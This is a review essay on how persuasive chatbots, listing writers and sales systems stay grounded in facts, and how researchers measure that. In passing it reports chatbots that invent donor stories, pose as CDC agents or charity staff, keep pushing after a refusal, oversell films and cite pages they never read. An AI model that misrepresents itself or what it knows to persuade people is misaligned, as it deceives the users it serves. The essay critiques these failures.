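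The rating instructions may account for some of the ties. Furumai and colleagues told the crowdworkers who read the simulated conversations that they did not need to consider factual accuracy. The crowdworkers could therefore find Maria's story just as persuasive as Maha and Maya's. A tie with the plain model is arguably a success for PersuaBot, which was meant to remove invented claims without becoming less persuasive.

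These ratings don't measure actual donations. The 160 crowdworkers knew that they were playing a role and that no money would change hands, although the instructions asked them to think seriously about whether they would donate and how much. They also had to send eleven replies before the chatbot released the code they needed to get paid, whereas a real persuadee could leave. The simulated users' decisions are even weaker evidence about giving, because in the published examples for the donation task, each soft user is scripted to donate after a few replies and each tough user is scripted to refuse.

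### Searching for support

PersuaBot searches for evidence only after choosing what to argue, so its searches favor one side, as those of ARGUS do. It doesn't look for reasons to doubt the charity unless the persuadee raises one, so its reply could mislead even if every claim in it were true. Robinson and colleagues built a debating system whose retrieval is explicitly one-sided. It stores arguments with a political score from 0 (left) to 100 (right). A left-wing debater can retrieve only arguments that score between 20 and 40, and a right-wing debater only those between 60 and 80.

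PersuaBot's reports to its developers could make its corpus more one-sided, because they only identify places where the persuader lacked supporting material. In one case, a simulated user asked how Save the Children promotes gender equality in education, and PersuaBot dropped its planned examples for lack of support. Furumai and colleagues then added more pages from the charity's website. When asked the same question again, the chatbot told the story of Roja, a five-year-old girl in Cambodia who attends one of the charity's early childhood centres. Filling gaps this way is sensible and makes the answer more informative, but the reports would not prompt anyone to add a critical audit.

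Furumai and colleagues acknowledge that PersuaBot checks factual claims but not opinions, and they warn that an opinion could be discriminatory. A more common problem is that facts and opinions are hard to separate. PersuaBot did not check the statement that a donation can save more children like Maha and Maya, even though the statement suggests that a small gift could pay for something like the sisters' treatment. In a health conversation with a simulated user who wanted to hear about new technology, the chatbot mentioned two reports on tracking a COVID-19 variant by its genes. It then added that such advances were making healthcare "more convenient and accessible for everyone", which the reports don't show, even if they exist.

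Some false statements come from the task instruction, which PersuaBot never checks. The health task's instruction describes the model as an agent of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and in one conversation the chatbot introduces medical advice with "as a CDC agent". The charity task's instruction specifies that the chatbot is not an official member of staff, but the chatbot still refers to "our" financial reports and "our" programmes. PersuaBot does better when asked directly. When a participant wondered whether they had hurt its feelings, it answered that it was an AI and had no feelings.

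It also repeats itself when a persuadee simply says no. The final prompt discourages repetition, but a bare refusal contains no question to research or worry to address, so the next draft tends to reuse the same appeals and facts. Furumai and colleagues found this problem in all four chatbots. They had not tuned the systems for it, because their simulated users explained their thoughts more freely than people did.

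Repetition can happen with a talkative persuadee too. In one conversation, the chatbot cited the charity's four-star rating from Charity Navigator, which evaluates charities. The simulated user asked what would stop the chatbot from lying. The chatbot replied that Charity Navigator had awarded the charity sixteen four-star ratings. The new detail may well be grounded, but it does not answer the user's question about the chatbot's honesty.

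More facts would only partly help, because the instructions don't tell the chatbot when to stop persuading. The travel and health instructions tell it not to give up if the user is uninterested, and the charity instructions tell it to suggest larger or monthly gifts if the user is willing. Furumai and colleagues suggest that future chatbots should eventually accept a refusal and end the conversation gracefully.

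### Persuaders built since

Later systems have mostly changed how a persuader picks its strategy or where its facts come from. None of those described here keeps PersuaBot's cycle of drafting, checking and replacing.

In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) returned to a fixed list, this time of 31 strategies drawn from psychology, economics and communication research. They prompted GPT-4o to choose one before each reply. In simulated donation conversations, 83% of persuadees said they intended to donate, compared with 76% when the model chose from the ten PersuasionForGood strategies and 55% when it had no list. Among persuadees who started out firmly against donating, the figures were 50%, 34% and 8%, in the same order. However, GPT-4o played both persuader and persuadee, so the persuader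 may have been unusually well matched to its audience.

The longer list added little variety. Almost half of the persuader's utterances used either an emotional appeal or the foot-in-the-door technique, which starts with a small request. People who read the conversations complained of repetitive wording, as PersuaBot's users had. The system also has no search, although some of the added strategies depend on facts. Using time pressure, for example, is honest only if there is a real deadline. The model used it in just 1.6% of its utterances, but had no source for checking whether a deadline was real.

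Two of PersuaBot's developers worked on a system that learns which strategy to use. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, trained a network to estimate how much reward each of 27 strategies would bring over the rest of the conversation. Agreement and larger donations raise the reward, and a change of mind lowers it. The estimate also depends on the persuadee's personality, which the system infers again at each turn.

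Once it has chosen a strategy, the system usually retrieves a finished sentence from the human persuaders in PersuasionForGood. To avoid repetition, it scores each candidate sentence i as follows:

$$\mathrm{MMR}(i) = \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(i,c) - (1-\lambda)\max_{j \in S}\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$$

Here c is the recent conversation, S is the set of sentences already selected, sim is cosine similarity, and λ sets the balance between relevance and novelty. If λ is 0.7, a sentence with a similarity of 0.8 to the conversation and 0.9 to an earlier selection scores 0.29. A less relevant but more novel sentence, with similarities of 0.7 and 0.2, scores 0.43, so the system selects it instead.

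This addresses PersuaBot's repetition but loses its fact-checking. The retrieved sentences come from people who were trying to win a donation, and RAP's stored answers had the same problem. In the paper's sample conversation, even the simulated persuadee starts acting as a fundraiser. It asks whether two dollars would "feel comfortable for you today" and adds that this could feed five children for a month. The system treats this as an offer to donate and replies, "That is great! Every little bit helps."

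Learning to choose a strategy may still help. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, trained a system to persuade residents to leave their homes during a fire, choosing an approach at each turn based on what the resident had just said. In tests with both simulated and real people, it achieved more evacuations than either a plain language model or a generic retrieval system, so relevant facts alone were apparently not enough for residents with different worries.

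A persuader can also start from the facts and fit the conversation around them. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) describes a chatbot that promotes recycling and public transport using a fixed list of facts, such as "Recycling one ton of paper saves 17 trees." After each message, a language model notes which facts the chatbot has covered, and the prompt for the next message includes the ones that remain. A persuadee who only says no will therefore still hear something new until the list runs out. The paper calls this component a fact-checking module, but it only tracks which facts the chatbot has mentioned, so the chatbot will present any errors in the list as facts.

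For formal debate, *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) uses a curated collection of evidence and mainly checks whether each headline claim is faithful to the passage beneath it. The collection ends in 2022, so the developers tell every debater to act as if it were still that year. This keeps a simulated debate fair but would not help someone asking about current policy. According to the paper, these checks also cannot guarantee that the system picked the strongest or most recent evidence.

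Other work instead changes the format of the conversation. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this on several tasks, including the donation task, in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*. Models now often call tools, such as a search engine, and reason about the results. In their setup, the model also uses a tool call to send the persuadee a message, and receives the reply as the result. The model keeps its earlier reasoning from turn to turn.

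With Qwen3.8-Flash as the persuader, the average simulated donation rose from $0.68 in ordinary chat to $0.76 with tool calling, out of a possible $2. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it rose from $0.67 to $0.69. Much of the difference seems to come from the opening request. Each conversation ended at the first valid decision to donate, so a small sum suggested as a start could become the final gift. When the ordinary chat version opened by mentioning less than a dollar and the tool-calling version did not, the same persuadees gave the tool-calling version $0.21 more on average with Qwen and $0.16 more with DeepSeek. When neither version did so, the tool-calling version raised about the same or slightly less. The team suggests that the same format could combine messages with real tools, in which case the persuader could search for a fact before writing the sentence that needs it. For the donation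 task, the team reports how much and how often persuadees gave, but not whether the persuader's claims were accurate.

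## How do sales and marketing systems keep to a given set of facts?

PersuaBot has to find its facts in a corpus, but a program that advertises a flat is given them in the property's record, which lists the price, floor area and number of bedrooms. A program that makes sales calls likewise starts with the terms of the offer. Such systems have to choose which facts to use and avoid adding others. *Hallucination Detection in LLM-enriched Product Listings* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), by a team at Amazon, defines hallucination as content that is "unfaithful to the source input". By that definition, even a true statement about a product is a hallucination if the source doesn't support it.

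### How AI Realtor chooses what to praise

In *AI Realtor*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that writes property listings rather than dialogue. They built it from about 50,000 listings on Zillow, a US property website. They distinguish "attributes", the measurable facts in a record, such as floor area, from "features", the attractive qualities an advertisement mentions, such as a bright room.

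The first part of the system, the grounding module, predicts which features will help sell a property. To train it, the team had a language model extract keywords from estate agents' descriptions. They then cut the list from 112,688 keywords to 1,114 and sorted these into a set of features. A language model marked which features each description mentioned, and a small neural network learned to predict those marks from the property's attributes. The network scores each feature from 0 to 1, and the system keeps those that score at least 0.5. Its predictions were right 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common answer.

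A high score shows that agents tend to mention a feature when they describe properties with similar records, not that the record supports the feature, despite the module's name. If agents usually praise the light in top-floor flats, a dark top-floor flat could score well for lighting. The language model that writes the listing also receives the attributes, which may prevent some of these mistakes, but neither of the published writing prompts includes an instruction to leave out unsupported features.

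The personalization module adjusts the scores to suit the buyer, who rates the importance of each feature from 1 to 5. If s is the network's score and r is the buyer's rating, the new score is

$$s + 0.01\,(r - 2)$$

The top rating therefore raises a score of 0.60 only to 0.63. The ten highest-scoring features go into the writing prompt. Most of the personalization probably comes from the prompt itself, which also includes a written description of the buyer's preferences and an instruction to emphasize whatever matches them.

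The marketing module looks for features that make the property stand out. It compares the listing with others in the same neighbourhood, zip code and city, and with the ten most similar listings that a search engine finds. Any feature in the top 30% of one of these groups can go into the description.

One participant in the team's experiment liked a listing that described its built-in storage as "a rarity in similarly priced listings". Another read that a loft was among the top 2% for amenities in Chicago and wrote, "What does that even mean. That is nonsense." The complaint was fair, because Wu and colleagues define the ranking as a comparison of the network's scores, not a count of amenities. "Top 2%" therefore seems to mean that agents would be unusually likely to mention amenities when describing such a loft.

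### What the buyers preferred

The team recruited about 100 people who knew Chicago's housing market. Each compared ten pairs of descriptions, with photographs and basic facts about the property, without knowing who or what had written them. They chose AI Realtor's descriptions over the agents' own 70% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a wider gap predicts more wins for the higher-rated player. AI Realtor scored 1,318, the agents 947, and plain GPT-4o, which was given only the attributes, 1,052. By the standard formula, AI Realtor's 371-point lead over the agents predicts an 89% win rate, but the team observed 70%. The ratings pool results against every opponent, so the observed win rate is a better measure of how AI Realtor compares with the agents.

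The agents had not known what each buyer wanted, but a version of AI Realtor without personalization still scored 1,151. In a further test, AI Realtor was compared with the agents' text after GPT-4o had polished it, and won 254 of 336 comparisons, lost 51 and tied 31. Smoother prose alone therefore doesn't explain AI Realtor's success, although it still had the buyers' preferences, and the polished text was written without them. These tests don't measure sales, since the participants only chose between two descriptions.

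### What the hallucination check covers

To check the listings for invented claims, the team had GPT-4o extract four "hard" attributes from each description: price, floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms. The score is

$$\text{Faithful}_{\text{hard}} = \frac{\text{mentioned attributes that match the record}}{\text{attributes mentioned}}$$

A listing that mentions all four and gets the floor area wrong scores 75%. One that mentions only the price, correctly, scores 100%.

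AI Realtor scored higher than the agents on this measure, whether GPT-4o or humans did the checking. Part of the agents' lower score came from loose rounding, such as "nearly 2,000 (1,828) sqft", which arguably isn't hallucination. AI Realtor and the agents scored about the same on two "soft" attributes, the address and Zillow's short tags such as "Private balcony". The human checkers agreed less on these, with a kappa of 0.58 compared with 0.74 for the hard attributes (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

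Wu and colleagues describe the result as comparable factual accuracy, but the check measures whether the record supports the claims, not whether they are true. The soft check is also lenient, because its instructions tell GPT-4o to count the tags as a good match if the description includes "a significant subset" of the true tags, and don't tell it to deduct points for invented tags.

Much of the persuasive language falls outside these six attributes. For example, the check doesn't cover the claims in AI Realtor's sample listings about "strong investment potential" and a community known for "top-tier safety".

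One comparison in the study shows how the hard check can miss a false claim. A fine-tuned model's description placed a house near a park with an Olympic-sized swimming pool. Plain GPT-4o's version wrongly advertised the house's own "rare, close-to-an-Olympic-sized swimming pool bonus". That version could still have scored 100% on price, area, bedrooms and bathrooms, and the participant preferred it because it was longer. Even a listing with no false claims would mainly mention the property's strengths, which raises the separate problem of selective argument.

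### Correcting a recommendation before the user sees it

AI Realtor's hallucination check was part of its evaluation, so the system has no step that corrects a listing. PC-CRS, a chatbot that recommends films, includes a correction step. Qin, Huang and colleagues (*Beyond Persuasion*, 2024) designed PC-CRS because recommendation chatbots often misdescribe films to make them appealing, for example by presenting *Mission: Impossible* as a comedy.

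PC-CRS retrieves the chosen film's record, and a language model picks one of six persuasive strategies. Most of these use a particular kind of fact: genre for a logical appeal, plot for an emotional appeal, awards for evidence-based persuasion, and ratings for social proof. The model drafts an explanation, and a second prompt, the critic, summarizes the draft's claims and compares them with the record. If the critic finds a problem, a third prompt rewrites the explanation to remove the false information while keeping the strategy. PC-CRS repeats this at most twice.

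The critic checks the draft against the film's record without seeing the conversation, so the user's requests don't influence the check. Qin and colleagues examined another chatbot's explanations and found that the less credible ones were more similar to the user's earlier messages, and less similar to the film's record, than the credible ones. For example, a chatbot may exaggerate the jokes in a thriller if someone asks for something funny. However, PC-CRS uses the same language model for writing and checking, so it may miss some of its own errors.

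The team tested PC-CRS with simulated users on two datasets. GPT-4 rated the credibility of its explanations at 4.15 and 4.20 out of 5, compared with 3.87 and 3.85 for the best competing system on each dataset. GPT-4's credibility ratings correlated moderately with those of human annotators (0.62).

For persuasiveness, GPT-4 rated its interest in watching a film from 1 to 5 after seeing only the title (i_pre), after reading the explanation (i_post), and after seeing the full record (i_true):

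$$\text{Persuasiveness} = 1 - \frac{i_{\text{true}} - i_{\text{post}}}{i_{\text{true}} - i_{\text{pre}}}$$

If interest starts at 2, rises to 3 with the explanation and reaches 4 with the full record, the score is 50%. PC-CRS averaged 82% on both datasets, compared with 77% and 80% for the best rivals. However, to keep the score between 0% and 100%, Qin and colleagues left out cases in which the explanation raised interest above the level reached with the full record. The chatbot oversells the film in those cases, so the score does not measure how much a rival gains by overselling.

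When the team put explanations of middling credibility through more rounds of correction, the explanations became more credible but sometimes less persuasive, because the rewriting step often just deleted the false claim. Deleting claims similarly weakened WikiChat's appeals. PersuaBot avoids this by looking for a true claim to replace the false one.

### Training a telephone salesman

*AI-Salesman* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) is about sales calls, where a customer can interrupt, object or ask how to claim the offer. The training material includes TeleSalesCorpus, a set of 2,000 artificial dialogues. One language model plays the customer and another plays the seller, while a dialogue manager tracks the stage of the call and gives the seller a suitable example from a real call. The sales tactics therefore come from real calls, but a language model invented the businesses and offers.

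In *Advancing E-commerce Merchants Telemarketing with Synthetic Data-Driven LLMs*, Gou, Xia and colleagues found that recorded dialogues from top salespeople, even when carefully cleaned, taught a model too little expert knowledge. The dialogues also contained enough small talk to draw the model away from the intended strategy.

AI-Salesman learns by reinforcement learning. At each point in a training dialogue, the model writes a group of candidate replies, and training makes those that earn more than the group's average reward more likely. The reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

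- **Reasoning:** how probable the model finds its own written reasoning, and how probable that reasoning makes the human expert's reply.
- **Format:** 1 if the reasoning and the answer follow the required layout, and 0 if they don't.
- **Length:** how close the reply is to the expert's in length. A reply of 30 words where the expert used 40 scores about 0.94 out of 1.
- **Similarity:** how close the reply is in meaning to the expert's, measured by comparing their vectors.

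None of these terms checks the reply against the details of the offer. Suppose an expert tells a customer that an advertising credit lasts 30 days, and a candidate reply changes this to 90. The two replies have the same format and length, and their vectors will probably be very close. The reasoning term doesn't change, because it uses the expert's answer in place of the candidate's. Training can still improve accuracy indirectly, by making the model's replies more like those of experts who usually get the facts right.

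During a call, a classifier identifies the current sales intent, such as explaining how to use the app. The system then retrieves a matching response template from a library that Zhang and colleagues compiled from successful calls. The template goes into the prompt with the customer's profile, the promotion details and the conversation so far.

GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10, using reference data for each call. The table shows the replies' scores for following the sales guidelines and for factual correctness. The base model is Qwen2.5-7B without sales training, and the fine-tuned model learned by imitating sales dialogues.

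| Skill | Guidelines: base | Guidelines: AI-Salesman | Facts: base | Facts: fine-tuned | Facts: AI-Salesman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the sales role | 4.83 | 5.81 | 5.70 | 5.90 | 6.50 |
| Analysing the customer's business | 5.42 | 5.96 | 6.44 | 7.15 | 7.87 |
| Introducing the promotion | 5.39 | 6.55 | 5.28 | 5.32 | 5.98 |
| Turning away idle chat | 4.36 | 5.49 | 4.35 | 4.68 | 5.52 |
| Handling objections | 4.60 | 6.24 | 3.92 | 4.64 | 4.65 |
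| Guiding the customer through the steps | 4.44 | 6.26 | 6.13 | 6.15 | 7.33 |

AI-Salesman scored higher than the base model on factual accuracy in all six skills, so using a reward without a fact check did not make it less reliable overall. Its lowest factual score was for handling objections, where it became much better at following the guidelines but was no more accurate than the fine-tuned model. Errors here could do the most harm, because a customer who objects is deciding whether to believe the seller.

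The contrast with practical guidance may come from what a script can contain. A template can include the location of a button in an app, which is the same on every call, but an answer to an objection depends more on the particular offer and the customer's business. Script content can't be the whole explanation, though, because another version of the system used the same script library and scored only 6.20 for facts when guiding customers. That version had ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that imitating noisy sales dialogues had trapped it in flawed habits, which fits what Gou and colleagues found.

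The team also asked 30 sales professionals to play customers and choose between the models' replies. The professionals preferred AI-Salesman to the base model in 88.5% of comparisons, but they were judging persuasiveness and professionalism, so their choices are weak evidence that the replies were correct.

### Retrieving facts, features or scripts

Each system uses retrieval for a different purpose. PC-CRS retrieves the facts about one film and can check a draft against them. AI Realtor already has the property's facts and retrieves other listings to identify which features stand out. AI-Salesman retrieves wording and tactics that worked in earlier calls, while the facts of the offer come from elsewhere in the prompt.

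Suppose a shop owner objects that an advertising credit will expire before they can use it. The record of the offer would give the expiry date. A comparison with similar offers might show that the credit is unusually large, which could help sell it but wouldn't answer the objection. A script could suggest a tactful reply to someone worried about wasting money, but the seller would still need the date.

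Scripts can also contain exaggerations, as RAP's stored answers can, because both come from people trying to persuade. Zhang and colleagues drew their library from successful calls, so a template could include an exaggeration that helped close a sale. They call the library "pre-verified" but don't explain what the verification involved.

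## How is grounding measured, and what do the measures miss?

AI Realtor could check a listing's price against a single field in the property's record. But a persuasive dialogue system can bring up almost anything, so researchers first have to extract the claims from its replies. They then look for evidence about each claim, label the claim based on what they find, and calculate the fact-checked rate, which is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

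### Scoring one reply

Suppose a chatbot raises money for the Lantern Fund, an invented charity, and uses the charity's website as its corpus. A persuadee asks where the money goes, and the chatbot replies: "That's a fair question. The Lantern Fund works in 40 countries and has been in Kenya since 1995. It spends 21% of its budget on fundraising and administration. Last year it built 12 schools in Kenya, and most of its schools are still open after ten years."

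The opening sentence contains nothing to check. The rest contains five claims.

| Claim | Evidence on the charity's website | Label |
|---|---|---|
| It works in 40 countries | A list of 40 countries | Supported |
| It has been in Kenya since 1995 | The same date on its history page | Supported |
| It spends 21% on fundraising and administration | The same figure in its annual report | Supported |
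| It built 12 schools in Kenya last year | A figure of nine in its annual report | Contradicted |
| Most of its schools are still open after ten years | None | Undecided |

If the undecided claim counts as a failure, the chatbot scores 60%. Leaving the claim out raises the score to 75%, and treating only contradicted claims as failures raises it to 80%. With S supported, C contradicted and U undecided claims, the calculations are

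$$\frac{S}{S+C+U}=\frac{3}{5} \qquad\quad \frac{S}{S+C}=\frac{3}{4} \qquad\quad \frac{S+U}{S+C+U}=\frac{4}{5}$$

This choice matters most for invented stories. No page on Save the Children's website contradicts the story of Maria, because charities don't publish evidence that would rule out such a story. A checker would probably have to label it undecided, so a score that ignores undecided claims would miss much of the hallucination it is meant to measure.

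The score also depends on how a checker divides the reply into claims. The claim about the 12 schools could become three: that the charity built schools in Kenya, that it did so last year, and that there were 12 of them. The annual report supports all but the number. Under the strictest rule, the same reply then scores five out of seven, or 71%, instead of 60%.

### Three ways to check claims

Furumai and colleagues checked PersuaBot and its rivals by showing crowdworkers each claim with at least three passages retrieved from the corpus. Three workers judged whether the passages supported the claim, contradicted it or left it undecided. The researchers then rechecked the undecided claims against the whole corpus, in case the search had missed a relevant page. They report the share of claims found to be supported after this recheck, so a claim that stays undecided lowers the chatbot's score.

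The recheck is sensible, but it can't lower the fact-checked rate, because it doesn't cover claims the workers had already accepted. The Lantern reply would score 60% under this protocol, or 80% if the recheck found a page about how long the schools stay open.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) needed a faster method because their chatbots made 466,769 checkable claims in conversations about British politics. GPT-4o extracted the claims, and a version with web search scored the accuracy of each one from 0 to 100. The team counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate.

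Two professional fact-checkers examined 198 messages to validate the method. The correlation between the model and the fact-checkers' average was 0.87 for the number of claims in a message and 0.84 for the accuracy of those claims. These correlations are high, but they don't show that 50 is the right cutoff between accurate and inaccurate claims. If the model had scored every message 15 points higher than the fact-checkers did, the correlation would be perfect, yet some inaccurate claims would be counted as accurate.

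The sample may also make the method look better than it is. The team chose messages whose average accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100, and it's easier to get a high correlation across a wide range than among ordinary messages, most of which are fairly accurate. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the validation doesn't show whether the scoring works equally well for the other models in the experiments.

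Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories. Their software extracted about 35 claims per conversation but kept only 12 or 13. It discarded vague generalities, value judgements, truisms and any claim that did not argue for the chatbot's assigned side. Sonar Pro, a web-searching model from Perplexity, scored the remaining claims from 0 to 100, and the team called a claim false if it scored below 40. The team relies on earlier work by Lin and colleagues for evidence that Sonar Pro's verdicts match those of professionals.

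Suppose a web-searching model gives the five Lantern claims scores of 95, 90, 90, 45 and 20. The claim about 12 schools gets 45 because the number is wrong but the schools are real. The last claim gets 20 because a newspaper has reported that most of the older schools closed.

Three of the five claims, or 60%, are accurate under the rule that Hackenburg and colleagues use. The rule that Costello and colleagues use excludes the claim about fundraising and administration, because that claim gives the persuadee no reason to donate. One of the other four claims scores below 40, so 25% are false. Subtracting 25% from 100% gives 75%, but this isn't comparable to the 60% accuracy rate, because it covers fewer claims and the claim that scored 45 is inaccurate under the first rule but not false under the second.

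| | Furumai and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues | Costello and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One organization's website | The web | The web |
| Judge | Three crowdworkers per claim | GPT-4o with search | Sonar Pro |
| Claims per conversation with people | About 3 | About 6 | 12 or 13, after filtering |
| Claims included | All that were extracted | All that were extracted | Specific claims for the assigned side |
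| Reported share | Supported | Accurate (above 50) | False (below 40) |

The number of claims per conversation partly reflects how much the chatbots wrote and what each team counted as a claim. Topics also differ in how much true material a chatbot can draw on. A charity publishes facts such as its founding date, but a chatbot arguing that a government controls people with aircraft trails has little to use.

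The method of averaging can also change the result. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the share of accurate claims in each conversation, then averaged those shares for each model. If one conversation contains one claim, which is accurate, and another contains 20 claims, half of them accurate, the average share is 75%, but only 11 of the 21 claims (52%) are accurate.

### Corpus support and truth

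The Lantern reply scores 60% whether the judge checks it against the charity's website or the web, but this is a coincidence. If the charity added a sentence to its website saying that most of its schools stay open for ten years, the claim would become grounded and the fact-checked rate would rise to 80%, even though the schools would still be closed.

A charity's website is a poor source for judging the charity, because the charity decides what goes on it. PersuaBot gave a charity's 85% spending figure to a persuadee who had heard of donations being misused and who later said they intended to donate. The charity's website can support the figure, but even if the figure is accurate, it describes how the charity classified its spending and doesn't show whether anyone misused the money.

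A web search is a better test when independent people have written about the charity. For a small organization, most of the relevant pages may repeat its own figures, so a judge that finds the same number on five websites could give it a high score without any independent evidence. Even with a corpus as large as the web, someone who can find out the truth still needs to check the claims.

For PersuaBot's health task, Furumai and colleagues used the CDC's pages on respiratory viruses. A public health agency has less reason than a fundraiser to present itself favorably, but its guidance can change. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, including 62 from US drug labels. A team that scored the same health conversation before and after such a change could get different fact-checked rates.

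An agency might revise a page because of new evidence or a change in policy, and a grounding check would treat both revisions the same way. Researchers who keep a dated copy of their corpus can at least reproduce their score. To find out whether the agency's advice was right, they would need outside evidence, such as the original trials or another country's guidance.

### Whether the model used its source

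A citation can support a claim even if the model never used the cited page. The model might answer from what it learned in training and then attach a page that happens to agree, which researchers call post-rationalization. As Walters and colleagues explain, Wallat and colleagues (2025) distinguish a correct citation, which supports the claim, from a faithful one, which led the model to make it. Wallat and colleagues found post-rationalization rates as high as 57% in a controlled test of one open model with deliberately altered documents, so the figure is not an estimate for chatbots in general.

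A checker can test faithfulness by changing the evidence. Suppose the Lantern Fund's page is edited to list 41 countries instead of 40. If the chatbot still answers 40 and cites the page, it probably wasn't relying on the page for the number. A check that only compared the claim with the page would have passed the original answer. The problem would appear when the charity expanded and the chatbot kept citing the charity's page for the old figure.

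Walters and colleagues found signs of this in a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When they asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, the model ran one search, got 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes and cited an outdated article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. Across all its searches in that part of the study, Luna answered from search snippets alone 53.6% of the time.

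The team then gave Luna and six open-weight model configurations identical search results. When the models opened no page, 6.4% of their answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when they cited a page they had opened. This is only a correlation, because the models may skip reading more often on certain kinds of question. A direct test on 50 sports claims gives stronger evidence. Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 outdated claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was already in its prompt.

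A model may not use a page even when it is in the prompt. With the same change, Qwen3-8b's errors fell only from 16 out of 49 to 8. The team also gave it prompts that named a footballer's old club and then supplied a page naming the new one. In the failed cases, the evidence influenced the model but not enough to change its answer. Measurements of the model's internal signals showed the new club ahead at first, before the old one overtook it in the final layers.

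In this study, a citation is "unfaithful" if the cited page contradicts the answer, which differs from how Wallat and colleagues use the term. Simply comparing the claim with the page can catch these cases. When the team asked open questions and requested a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current ones. Checking citations is therefore well worth doing, although it won't detect a model that ignored a page and happened to agree with it.

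### Claims about the chatbot itself

Fact-checkers can't use a charity's website to verify a chatbot's claim that it donates every month, but participants can penalize such claims in the honesty ratings that Furumai and colleagues collected. These ratings sometimes rank systems differently from the share of claims that checkers found support for. In conversations with people, checkers found support for slightly more of RAP's claims than of plain GPT-3.5's, but participants rated RAP lower for honesty (3.2 out of 5, compared with 3.8), probably because of its scripted personal stories and promises to donate.

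The rating is also less precise than a count of false claims. PersuaBot scored only 3.3 when it recommended Japan to tough simulated users. Furumai and colleagues suggest that raters took remarks such as "Japan is known for its delicious cuisine" as personal opinions, though that remark doesn't imply any human experience.

People can also miss it when a chatbot really is pretending to be human, or even like the pretence. One participant praised RAP for being so passionate that it seemed to have donated to the charity too, and said they had forgotten they were talking to a bot. A single score for a whole conversation also can't show whether a chatbot made one false claim about itself or ten. Gros and colleagues had raters judge individual turns, which would give a clearer count.

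### Benchmarks for retrieved arguments

Research teams can compare their systems more fairly if they share a corpus, a task and a set of judges. Touché, an annual series of competitions on computer argumentation, provided all three for debating systems in 2025. Each system had to argue against a simulated user for up to five turns, drawing on a collection of about 300,000 arguments taken from online debates (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Touché 2025*).

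The organizers adapted their four criteria from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. "Quantity" requires at least one argument, but no more than one attack and one defence. "Relation" requires a response that fits the conversation and opposes the user, while "Manner" requires clarity. Grice's "Quality" concerned truth, but here it means that a reader could deduce the response from the retrieved arguments, so it measures grounding rather than accuracy.

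The table shows the percentage of responses that met each criterion, as Gohsen, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues (2025) report in *Retrieval-Augmented Debating (RAD)*.

| System | Average | Quantity | Quality (grounding) | Relation | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70 | 95 | 17 | 82 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 94 | 26 | 74 | 67 |
| Organizers' baseline | 62 | 35 | 100 | 32 | 80 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 54 | 70 | 2 | 86 | 59 |
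| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 70 | 7 | 80 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 42 | 41 | 31 | 87 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 20 | 2 | 86 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38 | 35 | 5 | 94 | 17 |

The baseline copies the top search result, so all its responses are grounded, but only a third of them fit the conversation and oppose the user. GPT-4.1 won with only 17% of its responses grounded, because the final score weights all four criteria equally. The team behind the GPT, Gemini and Claude entries had instructed the models to base their arguments strictly on the evidence, but this was not enough to keep the responses grounded.

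These percentages measure whole responses, which can fail because of one unsupported addition, so they are not directly comparable with PersuaBot's far better figures. If a response contains four claims and each has an independent 80% chance of being supported, there is only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all four are. A system with a good fact-checked rate could therefore do badly on the Touché criterion.

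Touché also asked teams to build automatic judges, and none of the 13 entries beat a program that approved every response. On the Quality criterion, that program had an F1 score of 0.38, and the best entry scored 0.30. Of all the responses, 24% met the criterion, compared with only 15% to 20% of those approved by a judge, depending on the judge. Approved responses were therefore slightly less likely to be grounded than responses overall.

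The copying baseline probably accounts for some of this. It produced just over half of all the grounded responses, and many of them fit the conversation poorly, so a judge that scores fluent, relevant replies higher would tend to reject them. A simpler reason may be that the judge couldn't check whether a response was grounded, because it wasn't given the retrieved evidence. The judging prompt printed in *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) has fields for the issue and the arguments in the debate, but none for the evidence.

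Agreement among such judges is weak evidence that they are right. Miyaguchi and Johnston found that scores from Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet had an average correlation of 0.84, and those from the two GPT models 0.77. Yet none of these judges matched the official Quality labels well. In one debate, a user argued that photographs prove the Earth is round. GPT-4.1 was supposed to disagree but offered more evidence for a round Earth. All six of the team's judges marked the response as meeting all four criteria, but the official annotators marked it as meeting none.

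The official labels may also have problems. Miyaguchi and Johnston attribute the four failures to GPT-4.1 taking the user's side. But under the published definition, a response can take the wrong side and still follow from the retrieved arguments. They recommend that future competitions score factual accuracy, support from evidence, sound reasoning and usefulness separately.

The 2025 results are the latest for this task, because the four tasks listed in *Overview of Touché 2026* don't include debating. The newest models in the table date from May 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

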